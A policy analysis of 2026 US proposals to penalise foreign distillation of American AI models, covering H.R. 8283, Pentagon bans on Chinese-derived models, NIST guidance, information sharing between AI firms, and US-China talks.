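The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April by Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, would add penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, and IAPS gives the vote as 43 to 0. In June Huizenga tried to attach it to the House's annual defence bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment makes the Commerce Department responsible for the initial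 assessment and the public list of attackers, rather than the State Department as in the original bill.

The bill's central term is "model extraction attack". It means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
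- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train or improve another model

Under the bill, a breach of terms is therefore enough to count as an attack. Someone who opens one account under their real name and trains a small model on 500 answers has carried out an attack if the terms forbid such training. The bill sets no minimum number of requests and does not require harm. It exempts training that complies with the terms or that the model's owner has authorised.

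Officials could infer a customer's purpose from four kinds of evidence: the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, coordinated accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Suppose a French university tests Claude on thousands of programming problems while preparing its own model, but trains nothing on the answers. It would still show three of these signs. If its researchers also used several accounts under false names, to avoid special treatment from Anthropic, they would show all four and have misrepresented their credentials as well. They would be innocent of distillation, but they might have to convince an American official of that.

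Nationality matters only for penalties, which apply to foreigners. The bill covers anyone based in China or Russia, anyone directed from there, and any other foreign person who carries out an attack, so the French university could face penalties too. The bill does not define "United States person", so it is unclear whether a Chinese doctoral student in Boston could be penalized. The model's owner also has to be American, so the bill would not penalize a company that copied a closed model from Mistral, the French developer.

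### Penalties in the bill

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine who had carried out attacks. The State Department would publish the names of those active in the past year and could keep them online for up to five years. The president could also freeze their property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. The bill does not make distillation itself a crime, but anyone who wilfully broke those sanctions, such as a bank that moved a listed laboratory's money, would risk up to 20 years in prison.

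A committee of officials would also vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The vote would cover only companies identified after the first assessment, possibly to give distillers a last chance to stop. It would be due 210 days after the bill became law, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have 30 days of new conduct to consider.

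The bill would separately allow the same penalties against foreign businesses that knowingly resell accounts to people excluded by a firm's geographic limits. It would exempt services that only help people in China access the internet for free expression.

### Models derived from Chinese ones

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 addresses distillation from the opposite direction, by restricting the Pentagon's use of Chinese models. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act already keeps DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems. It also applies to contractors and allows waivers for research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would add ten more Chinese developers by name, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance. The bill appears hastily drafted, since it lists one of them as "Mistral-rival Minimax".

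The section would also ban any "derivative model", meaning one whose weights, parameters or training outputs come wholly or "in material part" from a listed developer's model. This covers both fine-tuned and distilled models. It would exclude an American company's model from Pentagon work if the company had distilled it from Qwen, even with Alibaba's permission. The section does not address Chinese companies that copy Claude.

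Section 1651 treats a fine-tuned version of Qwen the same way as an American model that was developed separately and then trained on some of Qwen's answers. The Pentagon has reason to worry about the fine-tuned version, because a hidden flaw in the original parameters could survive the changes. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that hidden traits pass much less easily to a model with a different origin. The American model could still learn visible mistakes or political bias from Qwen's answers, but its developer could look for those.

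It also doesn't define "material part". If Qwen generated 200 million of the 20 billion tokens of examples that a developer used to train its model, that is 1%, which may or may not count as material. A cautious defence contractor would probably avoid the model, and a developer who wanted the contract would avoid Qwen's outputs altogether.

Section 1652 of the same bill would require contractors to list the components of their AI systems, including each model's lineage, and to update the list within 48 hours of a request. The rule would work fairly well for fine-tuned models, whose parameters can reveal their origin. Distillation from text leaves much less evidence unless the teacher's answers carried a fingerprint, so the rule would depend on contractors' honesty. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen of the House inquiry into Chinese models similarly wrote that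 tracing a model's derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June. A month later, Democrats voted against opening debate on it because of the Iran war and the cost, according to an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). The House and Senate must also agree on a single text, so section 1651 could change or be removed.

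### A definition from NIST

The AI Cyber Defense Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST's director could also designate particular people or organisations as a concern. The bill's sponsors were Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 22 October 2026).

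NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open-model developers. The sponsors have limited the guidance by nationality but left this definition, the hardest question, to technical staff. NIST is a reasonable choice because it could set thresholds for scale and recommend that firms measure how often they block innocent customers. But firms could ignore voluntary guidance, and if NIST consulted mainly the largest firms, it might adopt their terms of use as its definition.

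### Three test cases

The measures differ most when applied to particular people. The table assumes that the closed model's owner is American and has not given the university permission.

| Measure | American university trains on a closed model's answers | American start-up fine-tunes Kimi K3 | Chinese laboratory buys transcripts from a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 (in force) | Not a target | Not a target | A target, but no penalty |
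| H.R. 8283 (bill) | An attack, but no penalty | Not an attack | Unclear |
| Section 1651 (bill) | No effect | Model barred from Pentagon work | Purchase makes no difference |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (bill) | Not a target | Not a target | Depends on NIST's definition |

The university has broken its contract, and H.R. 8283 would also classify its experiment as an attack. The university would not face sanctions, but a co-author in Toronto could be sanctioned for the same experiment. A university lawyer who already disliked the project would object to it more if federal law called it an attack.

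The start-up can sell its version of K3 to ordinary businesses under all of these measures, but it might lose the servers it rents if Moonshot were sanctioned, even though the start-up had copied nothing. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions could forbid.

Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts. Every condition in H.R. 8283's definition concerns querying a model, which a laboratory does not do when it buys old conversations. If the laboratory commissioned the conversations, officials could say it had directed an attack. But if the reseller had only saved the work of programmers in Shanghai, nobody made those requests in order to train a model. The bill would cover a foreign reseller for selling accounts. It would not cover an American data company that sold the same transcripts, although the House inquiry found that American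 firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

H.R. 8283 therefore applies more clearly to a foreign student who openly trains on 500 answers than to a laboratory that buys a million. Congress could correct this by limiting the bill to people who obtain outputs through fraud or circumvention and people who knowingly buy such outputs.

### The Entity List so far

At least two of the companies that Anthropic accused are already on the Entity List for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. It does not appear to have listed any laboratory for distillation.

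Zhipu's case suggests that a listing might do little to stop distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu was collecting Claude's reasoning through fraudulent accounts in June 2026, 17 months after it was listed. A listing restricts shipments of American goods and technology, but does little to stop a company from buying a model's answers through a reseller. It may even make those answers more attractive to a company that is short of chips.

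Freezing a company's property and banning all dealings with it would do more damage, but some of that damage would fall on Americans. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and Airbnb depends on Alibaba's models. A president might therefore sanction a small reseller long before sanctioning Alibaba.

### Distillation and chip controls

Supporters of H.R. 8283 argue that distillation undermines American limits on chip exports. The limits are meant to leave Chinese developers with too little computing power to match the best American models. A company that buys Claude's answers benefits from American chips that it could not legally import. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a loophole.

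How much distillation weakens export controls depends on how much computing power it saves. Suppose a model takes 100 units of computing power to develop, and export controls leave a company with 40. The company can develop the model only if distillation saves at least 60 units. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of what American firms spend, which would be a saving of at least 90 units. That is hard to believe as a general figure, since the student's developer still has to train a base model and do its own reinforcement learning. The reports that new chip rules could double the time between Moonshot's major models also suggest that chips remain a serious constraint.

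Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified to Congress that distillation had helped narrow the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6, according to Just Security. The same article cites the UK AI Security Institute, which estimated that closed models led open-weight ones at hacking by 4–7 months by the middle of 2026, down from 6–10 the year before. By the midpoints of these ranges, the lead Meserole described fell by ten months and the one the institute measured fell by two and a half. The two estimates measure different things, and neither separates the effect of distillation from that of better research or more chips. But Meserole's organisation represents the firms that want help, so the smaller, independent estimate deserves attention.

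There are also arguments for government action that do not involve chips. When Anthropic improved its defences, distillers seem to have moved to OpenAI's models and then to Google's. A sanction on Moonshot for copying Claude would still apply if it switched to copying Gemini. Intelligence agencies may learn things about a laboratory that firms cannot see in their own logs. Whitesides also argues that each month in which rivals cannot copy American models gives American firms time to build safeguards, though this assumes they would use the time that way.

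### Private terms and secret evidence

Critics can object that H.R. 8283 would let companies decide what counts as an attack on their country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write their own terms and can change them at any time. Google's terms for individuals once prohibited developing machine learning models of any kind. If Google restored that wording, the bill would treat more foreign researchers as attackers without any vote in Congress. Even the present terms are a poor basis for sanctions, because they forbid "competing" models without defining the word.

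American courts have been wary of giving private rules this much force. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main federal computer crime law narrowly, partly because a broad reading would have criminalized breaking ordinary computer-use policies. H.R. 8283 involves sanctions instead of prosecution, but that difference would do little to reassure a foreign university.

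The effect on research could be considerable. If a foreign group repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment on o1-mini's refusals without OpenAI's permission, it might be publicly listed as an attacker, even though its results would help people who worry about unsafe copies. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants it changed to stop large-scale extraction without discouraging legitimate research. An exception for small, openly published experiments would be a good start.

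The largest American firms would also gain influence over their competitors, because they would supply much of the evidence and the government would have to consult them. The government could not publish their confidential information without permission, and could put other evidence in a classified annex. A laboratory might then appear on the public list while the evidence against it stayed secret. The bill as introduced provides no hearing and no way to have a name removed. The House report on Chinese models also has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot fully check its conclusions either.

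One part of the bill could improve the public evidence. It would require the government to examine the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting distillation and to assess the economic and security effects of successful campaigns. If the government published error rates and measurements of distillation's effect on student models, it would supply facts that the firms have so far withheld. Congress could require this assessment first and decide on penalties afterwards.

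### Information sharing between rivals

The House committees' November report groups its recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know which models are running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. The section on sharing information and strengthening defences runs about five pages, and the section on imposing costs runs about one.

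Sharing helps because each firm sees only some of a distiller's activity. Suppose one account holder in 1,000 is a distiller, and a distiller is 20 times as likely as an innocent customer to show some suspicious pattern. Firms can combine what they know with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after sharing} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_n$$

Here $L_i$ is how many times more likely a distiller is than an innocent customer to produce the pattern seen at firm $i$. With one firm's evidence, the chance that the customer is a distiller is 2%. It rises to 29% if a second firm sees the same pattern, and to 89% if a third does.

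The calculation works only if innocent customers trigger the firms' alarms independently, and researchers do not. A group that compares Claude, GPT and Gemini on one benchmark sends all three the same thousands of questions. The second and third alarms then add almost no evidence to the first, but a system that treated the three as independent would calculate an 89% probability that the group was a distiller.

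Shared bans would make such mistakes worse. If three firms each wrongly banned a different 100 customers, each of the 300 would lose one supplier but could go to another. If the firms also copied each other's bans, all 300 would lose all three suppliers. Firms could avoid this by sharing the evidence, such as network addresses and payment details, and deciding separately whom to ban.

Uncertainty about competition law also limits what American AI firms share about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Just Security. A firm can generally refuse a customer on its own, but competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may be taking part in an illegal boycott, and lawyers cannot be sure where cooperation on distillation falls. A 2015 law protected companies that exchanged information about cyberattacks, but it may not cover information about distillers, who pay for their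 answers and do not have to break into anything.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act is meant to remove this doubt. Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill would let firms share information and help one another against listed security risks, including distillation by adversaries. A version that the U.S. Congress printed as a proposed amendment counts software, hardware, data and staff as forms of help.

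Price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts would remain illegal. Firms would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). These limits are sensible, but notifying the Justice Department would not inform customers, so a researcher banned by three firms in a week would still not know whether they had acted together.

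An agreement between firms about how much reasoning to show would be more harmful than a shared list of fraudulent payment cards. If the American firms had agreed in early 2025 to keep reasoning traces hidden, OpenAI might never have shown customers more of its models' reasoning in response to DeepSeek's R1. The Justice Department should treat such an agreement as a restriction on the product, even if the firms' purpose is to stop distillation.

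H.R. 8283 would carry less risk of collusion because firms would report in confidence to the Commerce Department instead of to one another. However, the department would learn more about the firms' customers.

### China's position and the talks in Chengdu

The Chinese government rejects the accusations and has warned of countermeasures. It could, for example, limit exports of rare earths or restrict foreign access to China's best models, which it has reportedly considered already. Restricting access would hurt many of the American companies that now rely on those models.

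At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials said privately that they might act against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as theft, which will be difficult because American law does not clearly treat a model's outputs as anyone's property.

The United States and China might find it easier to agree on fraud and privacy. China's internet regulator is already investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over users' data, and has its own reasons to act against covert use of American models. The two governments could start with rules against false identities, resold accounts and the sale of private conversations. These rules would cover much of the conduct that Anthropic described, and a foreign university could still train a small model on answers it had bought openly without the United States treating it as an enemy.
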